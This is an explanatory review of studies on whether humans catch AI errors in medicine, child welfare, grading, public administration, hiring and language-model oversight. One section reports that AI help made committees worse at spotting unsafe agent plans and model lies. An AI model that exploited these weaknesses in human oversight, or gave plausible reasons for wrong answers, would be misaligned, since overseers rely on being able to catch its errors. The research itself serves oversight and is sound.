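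The second mistake is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%. The AI gives 30%, based on the same shadow. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats it as more evidence of the abnormality and, with the weights above, moves up to about 50%. But the AI's estimate adds no new information about the shadow, and because it is lower than the radiologist's, it might even be a reason to move down.

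Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of movement when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw the prediction gave higher probabilities on average than those who didn't, while correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists might report whichever was higher, their own probability or the AI's, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed disease. That can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. The researchers hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis, so it is less certain than the average effects.

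This result is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, because that study looked separately at the cases where following the AI was a mistake. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight across all cases and still be misled when it is wrong. Telling that radiologist to be more sceptical might prevent some of those errors, but the radiologist would then make even less use of the AI's correct predictions.

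About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. In simulations, the best arrangement usually assigned a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, the best arrangement would assign many more cases to radiologists using the AI.

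### Hospital records and screening trials

Doctors in practice have more time to get used to a system than participants in an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it reported a clot and 97% when it didn't. They rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but 12% by the second year.

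We can't tell from agreement alone whether this was an improvement. The radiologists may have learned to stop rejecting real clots, they may have become careless and started accepting false alarms, or the tool itself may have improved and raised fewer false alarms. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots while others accepted nearly all of them, so unless their patients differed greatly, some of the radiologists were making mistakes. Patient deaths didn't change, which is reassuring, but a modest number of extra missed clots or false diagnoses might not have changed the number of deaths detectably.

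The best evidence that doctors can do better with AI comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden, whose main results came out in 2025 and 2026, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports the results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
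|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The follow-up between screenings reveals many of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, which the screening records alone would not show. It can't show whether the extra cancers found with AI would ever have caused harm, or whether finding them saved lives.

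But the trial compares two whole procedures, so it doesn't show that radiologists corrected the AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and also helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The gain could have come entirely from cancers that the AI pointed out and the radiologists accepted. The rate of false alarms may have stayed the same because radiologists dismissed the AI's wrong marks, or because the AI made few of them. To tell which happened, researchers would need the AI's output, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis for each woman.

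Colonoscopy trials also leave this question open. Sánchez describes two, from 2019 and 2020, in which AI marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. In one, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the other, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, mostly because doctors found more small adenomas. A doctor can check each mark immediately by looking more closely at that spot, so false alarms are easy to reject. The doctor still has to find any growths the AI fails to mark.

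Routine use of AI may weaken that ability. In a 2025 study that Sánchez also reviews, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics started using AI. The study compared periods before and after the change, so differences between the patients or other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, these doctors would also find fewer of the adenomas that the AI misses.

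## Do teachers and public officials correct wrong scores?

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline staff a risk tool, but a software fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether call workers override wrong scores in real cases, where researchers could not ethically have planted errors.

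### A fault at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. For each child involved, the tool estimates the risk that the county will later place the child outside the home and the risk that someone will report the child again. It turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

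The tool uses county records on earlier welfare contacts, criminal justice, mental health and other areas. Because of the fault, some database queries wrongly returned zero. Some displayed scores were therefore too low and others too high, though most were right or nearly right.

The researchers later reran the same model on the proper records to recover the correct scores. The reconstruction is imperfect because records change as a case develops. For example, a different adult may have become the suspected perpetrator. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think such changes mattered less than the fault. But if investigations add new facts to the records, the original scores of some investigated cases could wrongly appear too low.

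The analysis covers 11,802 calls and leaves out those that the law required the county to investigate.

| Cases after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all other cases | about 30% |
| Flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Flagged as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Should have had a flag, whatever the display showed | 71% |

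Workers thus overrode 43% of the mistaken flags. The study doesn't give the override rate for correct flags, but it must have been close to 29%, because workers investigated about 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, and this share hardly varied with the displayed score. These two rates give a d′ of about 0.4, similar to that of the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment.

The workers did better when the tool understated the risk. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated cases that should have been flagged about as often as cases that were flagged. When a score was too high, they were less likely to investigate than when it was correct, but only for scores in the top range. Missing a child in danger is usually the worse mistake, so workers may have looked harder for reasons to investigate than for reasons not to.

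Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated only 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, apparently even where the faulty display showed a low score. This is puzzling, because a low score is unlikely to have encouraged them to investigate. The tool may have led staff to read records more carefully in general, or there may have been too few cases with badly understated scores to show a difference.

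The investigators' findings support the call workers' decisions. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but to only 15% of the others. Nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases the call workers closed.

### What the workers could see

Call workers heard the caller's account and could look up the county records themselves. Those records were correct even when the tool had misread them. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw information.

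The tool gave workers a number without any reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have noticed an incorrect zero. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

The workers seem to have corrected individual cases without realising that the tool was broken. They didn't need to suspect a particular score to correct it, because a worker who reads the file and forms her own opinion will tend to disagree more often with wrong scores than with correct ones. This works only if workers keep reading the file. Staff who joined after the tool was introduced may never have learned to decide without a score, and the study can't show whether they would have done as well.

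Workers could catch these miscalculated scores because they had access to facts that the tool had processed incorrectly. They don't have that advantage when the tool's data are correct but its prediction is poor.

### Black and white children in Allegheny County

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared four years of the Allegheny workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have done. Under the tool alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. The gap was 9 points under the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they weighed a family's whole situation and adjusted for things the tool handled badly. The researchers reached the same main conclusion in an extended analysis using updated data from the county.

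A comparison of investigation rates can't show whether workers corrected the tool's errors, although *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this result as workers reducing bias by overriding "erroneous decisions". Workers could also have narrowed the gap by closing cases of Black children who were in real danger, or by investigating white families needlessly. On the other hand, the tool may exaggerate the difference in risk, because county records partly reflect how closely agencies have watched a family in the past.

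Introducing the tool didn't widen the gap in investigations either. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that workers sent a slightly smaller share of Black children's cases for investigation than before, and a slightly larger share of white children's. Among cases that deserved a mandatory flag, workers were no less likely to investigate families from richer neighbourhoods.

*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues also found a smaller disparity when workers and algorithm made the decision together, but their baseline was the algorithm alone, while the experiment's baseline was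 workers without an algorithm.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

Unlike hotline workers, who have to predict the future, teachers checking a mark can often work out the right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the mark came from a colleague and told the others that it came from an AI system.

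The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so it deserved 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Average gap, in points | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as AI's |
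|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. After adjustment for teachers' subject, region and personal characteristics, the remaining gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger under the AI label. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 points (about 14%) larger. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

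Under either label, though, teachers' final marks were closer to the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh than when it was too lenient. On average, they removed about half of the error in harsh suggestions and less than 40% of the error in lenient ones. They may have left some of the lenient error in place out of kindness. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and troubled homes as reasons to depart from a strict mark, and a teacher who gives 4 for work worth 2 may simply want to encourage the student.

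The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated their technological skills highly. In these groups, the AI label widened the gap by 0.44 to 0.53 points. The effect was close to zero among older teachers, science teachers, and those with less education or less confidence in their technological skills. The differences between groups are uncertain because some of the margins of error overlap.

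Goulas and colleagues think teachers let harsh AI marks stand because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. They also rated the supposed AI as less able than the supposed colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh.

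The effect appeared even though teachers were generally sceptical about AI marking. Their willingness to let AI grade students averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. Every suggested mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would change correct marks to wrong ones. The errors were also unusually easy to find, because the list showed which answers were right. Teachers marking a pile of essays without such a list might defer to the AI more, or they might rely more on their own judgement.

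### Advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also accept a wrong score because it matches what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence and tested for it in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, while others believed a human expert had made it.

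In the first experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no automation bias in this sense. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background and found the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency was about as strong when the prediction came from an algorithm as when it came from an expert.

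The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the same officials might respond differently later. But other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants could also explain the result.

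Prior beliefs unrelated to ethnicity also affect how officials respond to algorithmic advice. In *'Just like I thought'*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers will reject some wrong recommendations but will be hard to correct when their intuition is wrong.

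### Override rates in public offices

Most public bodies that use such tools have never run an experiment on them, and outsiders can see only how often staff change the result. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, Polish job centres used a computer system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people and decide what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe how the system shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal.

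The clerk was therefore the main safeguard against a wrong profile, but clerks changed the profile the computer assigned in fewer than one case in 100. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed clerks and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal.

Catalonia's prisons have used the risk tool RisCanvi since 2009. Psychologists, social workers and other staff regularly assess each prisoner and enter their findings into a program that calculates a risk level. Around 100 "validators" then set the final level. An official told AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, that the final level matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an outside audit, likewise found changes in less than 5% of cases and concluded that the system runs with minimal human intervention.

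By contrast, Allegheny's workers closed about a third of the cases flagged for mandatory investigation, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

An override rate can't show whether staff overrode the right cases, but it does limit how many errors they could have caught. Even if every override fixed a mistake,

catch rate ≤ override rate / e

where e is the algorithm's error rate. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed fewer than 1% of them caught less than a tenth of the errors. Nobody knows the real error rate, because there is no agreed right profile for an unemployed person.

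RisCanvi's predictions are easier to check. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit in the Catalan justice department's repository, compared the algorithm's ratings with what prisoners later did. The full version of the assessment failed to give a high-risk rating to 72% of the people who later reoffended violently, and gave one to 10% of those who didn't reoffend. At the audit's reoffending rate of about 5%, 1,000 such assessments would miss roughly 36 future violent offenders and give a high-risk rating to 94 people who wouldn't reoffend.

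That makes 130 wrong ratings, and staff would have changed at most 50, so they can't have corrected more than about 38% of the errors. The true figure is probably much lower. But no one could have foreseen many of these errors. A high rating also isn't necessarily a mistake just because the person stayed out of trouble, especially if the prison responded to it with treatment or closer supervision.

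Low override rates can also hide disagreement that staff express earlier in the process. In Poland, clerks interviewed people and recorded their answers from fixed lists, such as a list of 22 main obstacles to finding work. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong could in principle have chosen a different answer, and the log would have shown no override. Staff fill in the 43 items in RisCanvi's full assessment, so their judgement shapes the result before a validator sees it.

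Martínez Cristóbal argues that human oversight of RisCanvi and VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for assessing domestic violence risk, is ineffective in practice because of automation bias and institutional pressure to be cautious. The RisCanvi figures fit that argument, but they would look the same if most validators had examined the case and agreed with the score.

Some evidence suggests that professionals can use such a tool sensibly. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked online workers, students and professionals, including people who use RisCanvi at work, to predict reoffending with a machine-learning version of that tool. Predictions became more accurate after people saw the algorithm's estimate, and the professionals generally did best. Afterwards, professionals said they wouldn't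 want a fully automated system but valued the tool for double-checking difficult cases. However, they made these predictions in a study, without a queue of prisoners awaiting decisions.

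## Do reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations?

Discrimination is harder to check than a wrong mark on a test, because it usually shows only when somebody compares many decisions. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 men but only 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. It would have rejected about 50 of the 60 rejected women even if they had been men. A reviewer who looks at one rejected woman has about a one-in-six chance of seeing a victim of the bias, and the victim's file may contain nothing that distinguishes her from the other rejected women.

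Experience has limited value here. Even a reviewer who kept a perfect tally would need to see nearly 400 men and 400 women to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. If ten people share the work, each sees only a tenth of the cases.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes FairAware, a tool that lets users check a job-matching algorithm in two ways. They can compare groups, using 10,000 constructed candidate records, or test whether changing a candidate's gender changes the recommendation. The second test can reveal bias in a single case, but it can miss bias that works through something related to gender, such as a career break. Ordinary reviewers also can't usually rerun the algorithm. Most studies of biased recommendations therefore measure gaps between groups in the final decisions and don't report how often reviewers catch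 biased recommendations.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

Reviewers might correct a bias if told about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this in a 2023 experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. The researchers measured work performance by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They measured trustworthiness by lending each applicant about €4.30, tripling it, and letting the applicant decide how much to pay back. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured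 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals from the two countries each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without an AI, 474 to use a fair one and 477 to use a generic one. Personnel staff earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers received what their borrower repaid. Everyone could see the applicants' gender and nationality. Participants with an AI also saw how it graded each characteristic, so the generic AI's preference for men appeared as plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The researchers also warned them that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

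These participants knew something that reviewers would normally need hundreds of cases to discover, but they still followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

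Participants had stated their preferences before they saw any applicants. Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. These preferences predicted people's choices about equally well with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. The researchers had worried that a fair AI might give prejudiced reviewers a neutral baseline from which to discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, but the fair AI didn't reduce the influence of people's preferences either.

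Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but those who had one earned no more than those who didn't. That fits the definition of algorithm aversion, although the AI's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers trained it on the same pool of applicants and didn't set any aside for a separate test. And aversion gave only partial protection, since the generic AI still moved choices towards men. (Participants also had a financial reason to follow it. By the researchers' estimates it was right about 91–92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair AI.)

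The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants. These participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially on "soft" qualities such as interview performance. They also wanted feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that one reason the warning had so little effect is that a reviewer may know a tool discriminates without thinking it is their job to correct it.

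*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI make together, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias that reviewers add.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied reviewers who hadn't received any warning. They recruited Americans online to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, half of them high-status and well paid and the other half low paid. After exclusions, the analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 shortlists.

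For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, with names and student organisations that signalled their race. The fifth was unqualified. Other people had rated the four qualified work histories as about equally good. Any shortlist that left out the unqualified candidate had to include two people from one group and one from the other, so a single shortlist could not show bias.

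The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. For "moderate" bias, they measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates, then used those rates or reversed them. For "severe" bias, the AI recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were in the majority.

| AI's recommendations | AI | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
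|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still favoured its preferred group in 85–91% of shortlists.

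Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased, so they had almost no chance to notice a pattern. The résumés also gave them little reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, which made it easy to let the AI decide. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers follow biased recommendations when candidates are close, but much weaker evidence that they would follow a biased AI in rejecting a clearly better candidate.

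People who thought little of the AI could still be influenced by its bias. Among those who said afterwards that its recommendations were unimportant, severe bias in line with common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by about 4 percentage points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. They may have recognised only the familiar kind of discrimination, but this was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on hiring recommendations when they noticed the bias.

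Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures which ideas people associate, here race and social status, by how quickly they sort words and pictures. Employers often use such tests in bias training. People who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This result also combines choices made with and without AI, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist biased recommendations.

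### Reviewers' politics

Welfare for immigrants is a more divisive subject than hiring, where reviewers may have no strong feelings about the candidates. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*, by Dores Cruz, Starke and colleagues, describes three experiments in which 5,798 participants each made 20 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. They reviewed recommendations from algorithms with and without systematic bias.

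Participants didn't reliably correct the algorithms' errors and sometimes made matters worse. Democrats and Republicans showed different partisan biases, so the kind of mistake depended on the reviewer's party. Paying participants for accuracy or giving them clearer instructions reduced their errors, but the gains were modest and came mainly from Democrats, according to the abstract in EASP's conference programme, *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026). Even then, participants made more errors than the algorithms did.

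Opposite biases among reviewers can also cancel out in overall approval rates. If half of an office's staff wrongly refused some immigrants who qualify for support, and the other half wrongly approved the same number who don't, the overall approval rate for immigrants would look right despite many wrong decisions. To find the problem, the office would have to compare its reviewers with one another as well as comparing locals with immigrants.

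### When reviewers narrowed the gap

Some field studies give much more favourable results for human reviewers. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found much smaller disparities in final child welfare decisions than under the algorithm alone. Kaya and Bogers found that Danish recruiters chose more women from the AI's list than they would have by following its top recommendations.

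Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. These two studies compare reviewed decisions with the algorithm alone, while the Joint Research Centre compared people who had AI with people who didn't. The Washington experiment allows both comparisons. When the AI always favoured White candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured them in 90% of shortlists, so they reduced its bias slightly. But without AI, they had favoured White candidates in only 49%. The difference in comparisons doesn't explain all of the conflict, because in *Better Together?* child protection workers with an algorithm investigated fewer Black children than workers without one.

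Reviewers can narrow a gap without recognising it, as *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) shows. The study examined 130,705 assessments of jobseekers by 892 Swedish caseworkers, mostly from 2022. An algorithm predicted each person's chance of finding work and recommended either a support programme or searching alone. Caseworkers overrode the recommendation in 13.5% of cases.

| Share assigned to a programme | Algorithm alone | Caseworkers |
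|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Older jobseekers | 9.4% | 14.0% |
| Younger jobseekers | 8.7% | 12.7% |

Immigrants had a harder time finding work, so some difference was reasonable. Rambjer allows for this with the formula

bias = p₁ × (m₁ / m) − p₂ × (m₂ / m)

where p is the share of a group assigned to a programme, m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average chances of finding work without one, and m is the average for everybody. If natives were 1.5 times as likely to find work, for example, immigrants should be 1.5 times as likely to get a programme. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants 2.4 times as often, and after the adjustment a gap of about 7 percentage points remained. This standard is debatable. An algorithm that correctly selected everyone below a fixed chance of finding work could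 still fail it, because groups with similar averages can have very different numbers of people at the bottom.

Caseworkers closed most of the gap between immigrants and natives, but they may have done so without noticing it. They gave a programme to 9.3% of the people whom the algorithm recommended for searching alone, and withheld one from 53.7% of those it recommended for a programme. Applying these rates equally to both groups would have given a programme to about 15.3% of immigrants and 11.7% of natives, close to the actual figures. The gap narrows because a larger share of immigrants had programme recommendations that caseworkers could overturn, while a larger share of natives had recommendations to search alone. The same effect could account for part of the narrowing in Allegheny County and Denmark.

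The Swedish caseworkers' overrides also introduced a bias against women and increased an existing one against younger people, if a programme counts as a benefit. That isn't certain, because natives whose caseworkers overrode more often were less likely to have full-time work six months later. At the average override rate, their chance of having it was an estimated 1.6 or so percentage points lower than with no overrides. There was no clear effect on immigrants. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at choosing people who could find work on their own.

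The reviewers in these studies also had different information. Participants in the hiring and lending experiments knew little that the AI hadn't used, so their own preferences could influence the result more. Allegheny's workers could consult full records and the caller's account. The Danish site hid candidates' gender, which made it harder for recruiters to favour men or women deliberately. But extra information doesn't guarantee fairness, as the racial gap in Virginia judges' leniency showed.

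Reminding people about bias may reduce bias in their own decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 lay people make parole decisions without AI, with AI, and with AI plus a chart of its possible ethnic bias. With the chart, participants showed less sex and ethnic bias than they did unaided, and slightly less than with the AI alone. But the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations across groups and generated the bias levels in the charts at random, so participants had no real bias in the AI to correct.

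## Can reviewers catch the mistakes of language models?

Most of the recommendations discussed so far were scores or short answers. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, write whole documents and give reasons for their answers, so a reviewer has much more to check. A hospital discharge summary, for example, may contain 40 separate statements. If each has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, about a third of summaries will contain at least one error. If a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, about one in seven of the summaries they sign will still contain at least one.

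Seeing the reasons for a recommendation can help reviewers catch errors, as it did for loan evaluators who noticed contradictions between the factors behind a recommendation. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Sánchez thinks fluent, assured wording may make people more likely to accept automated advice, though none of the studies in that review tested this directly. Errors can also be harder to locate in text. A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a scan can look at that spot again, while the error in a page of text may be one wrong word. Some errors don't show in any single output. For example, people shortlisting job candidates reproduced the racial preferences of language models, which don't show in any one recommendation.

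### Fewer corrections behind the same average

Shi and colleagues compared committees of three people with an AI model on questions related to AI safety. They also tested whether people answer such questions better with AI help. In October 2026 they reported 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting lies by language models and answering factual questions.

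In one form of help, people saw up to three possible answers from the model, each with a short reason. The answers came in random order, without showing which one the model ranked highest. Committees with this help were right on 61.7% of the questions, compared with 62.5% for unassisted committees, so the help seems to have made almost no difference overall. But the effect differed between the questions that the model got wrong by itself and those it got right. The table converts the published percentages into results per 1,000 questions.

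| | Model wrong (347) | Model right (653) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted committees right | 127 (36.7%) | 498 (76%) | 625 |
| Committees with suggested answers right | 71 (20.6%) | 546 (84%) | 617 |

The committees' accuracy fell 16 points where the model was wrong and rose 7 points where it was right. These changes nearly cancelled out because the model was right almost twice as often as it was wrong. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same changes in accuracy would have raised the committees' overall accuracy by about five points. The help would then have looked successful, even though the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors.

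This matters if the committee's job is to correct the model. When the committee saw the model's suggested answers, the two more often made the same mistakes. As a result, even someone who always picked the correct answer when either the committee or the model had it would reach only about 72% accuracy, down from 78% when the committee worked without seeing the suggestions.

The other form of help split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers the model was confident about and left the rest to the person. Accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, while overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. By a rough calculation, people's ability to tell the model's wrong answers from its correct ones (d′) stayed at 0.4 to 0.5, so they mostly just agreed with the model more often. With the suggested answers, d′ fell from about 0.4 to 0.2, so people also got worse at telling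 wrong answers from correct ones.

People often missed a correct answer among the model's suggestions. In one of the lie-detection tasks, when the top suggestion was wrong but another was right, those who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Picking at random from the list, which had at most three answers, would have worked better. The study doesn't show whether the model's reasons persuaded them or they would have made the same mistake unaided.

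Help also made people miss more of the errors that matter most for safety. Unassisted committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while committees given the two kinds of help correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%. The assisted committees did better than the unassisted ones on safe plans.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The unassisted committees never saw the model's answer, so their 36.7% measures how often they could have corrected the model, not how often they overrode it. On some factual tasks, the model that helped people had no web search but the comparison model did, so people didn't always see the answers that the researchers scored.

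### Looking for evidence against an answer

People may do better if they have time to look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 freelancers in Britain 48 difficult questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each, read an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

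The model was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time, so their research made them no more accurate than if they had accepted every model answer. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, which the model had generated to help them check its answer. This group was right 73% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged only 39% of these points likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

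Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

If a search would often expose an error, people can reasonably become slightly more confident in an answer when they search and find none. But some searches should turn up evidence against a wrong answer, so people who weighed all the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for *any* of the model's claims. A wrong legal answer may describe several rules correctly and then apply the wrong one, so most of the claims a person looks up will be correct. A trained lawyer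 would be more likely to know which claim the answer depends on.

The researchers also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they didn't question the model at all. These results are only suggestive, since harder questions probably led to longer conversations too, but people may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. That strategy can beat the model as long as people can answer some questions the model gets wrong, but it will catch fewer errors as models improve.

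### An assistant that is always wrong

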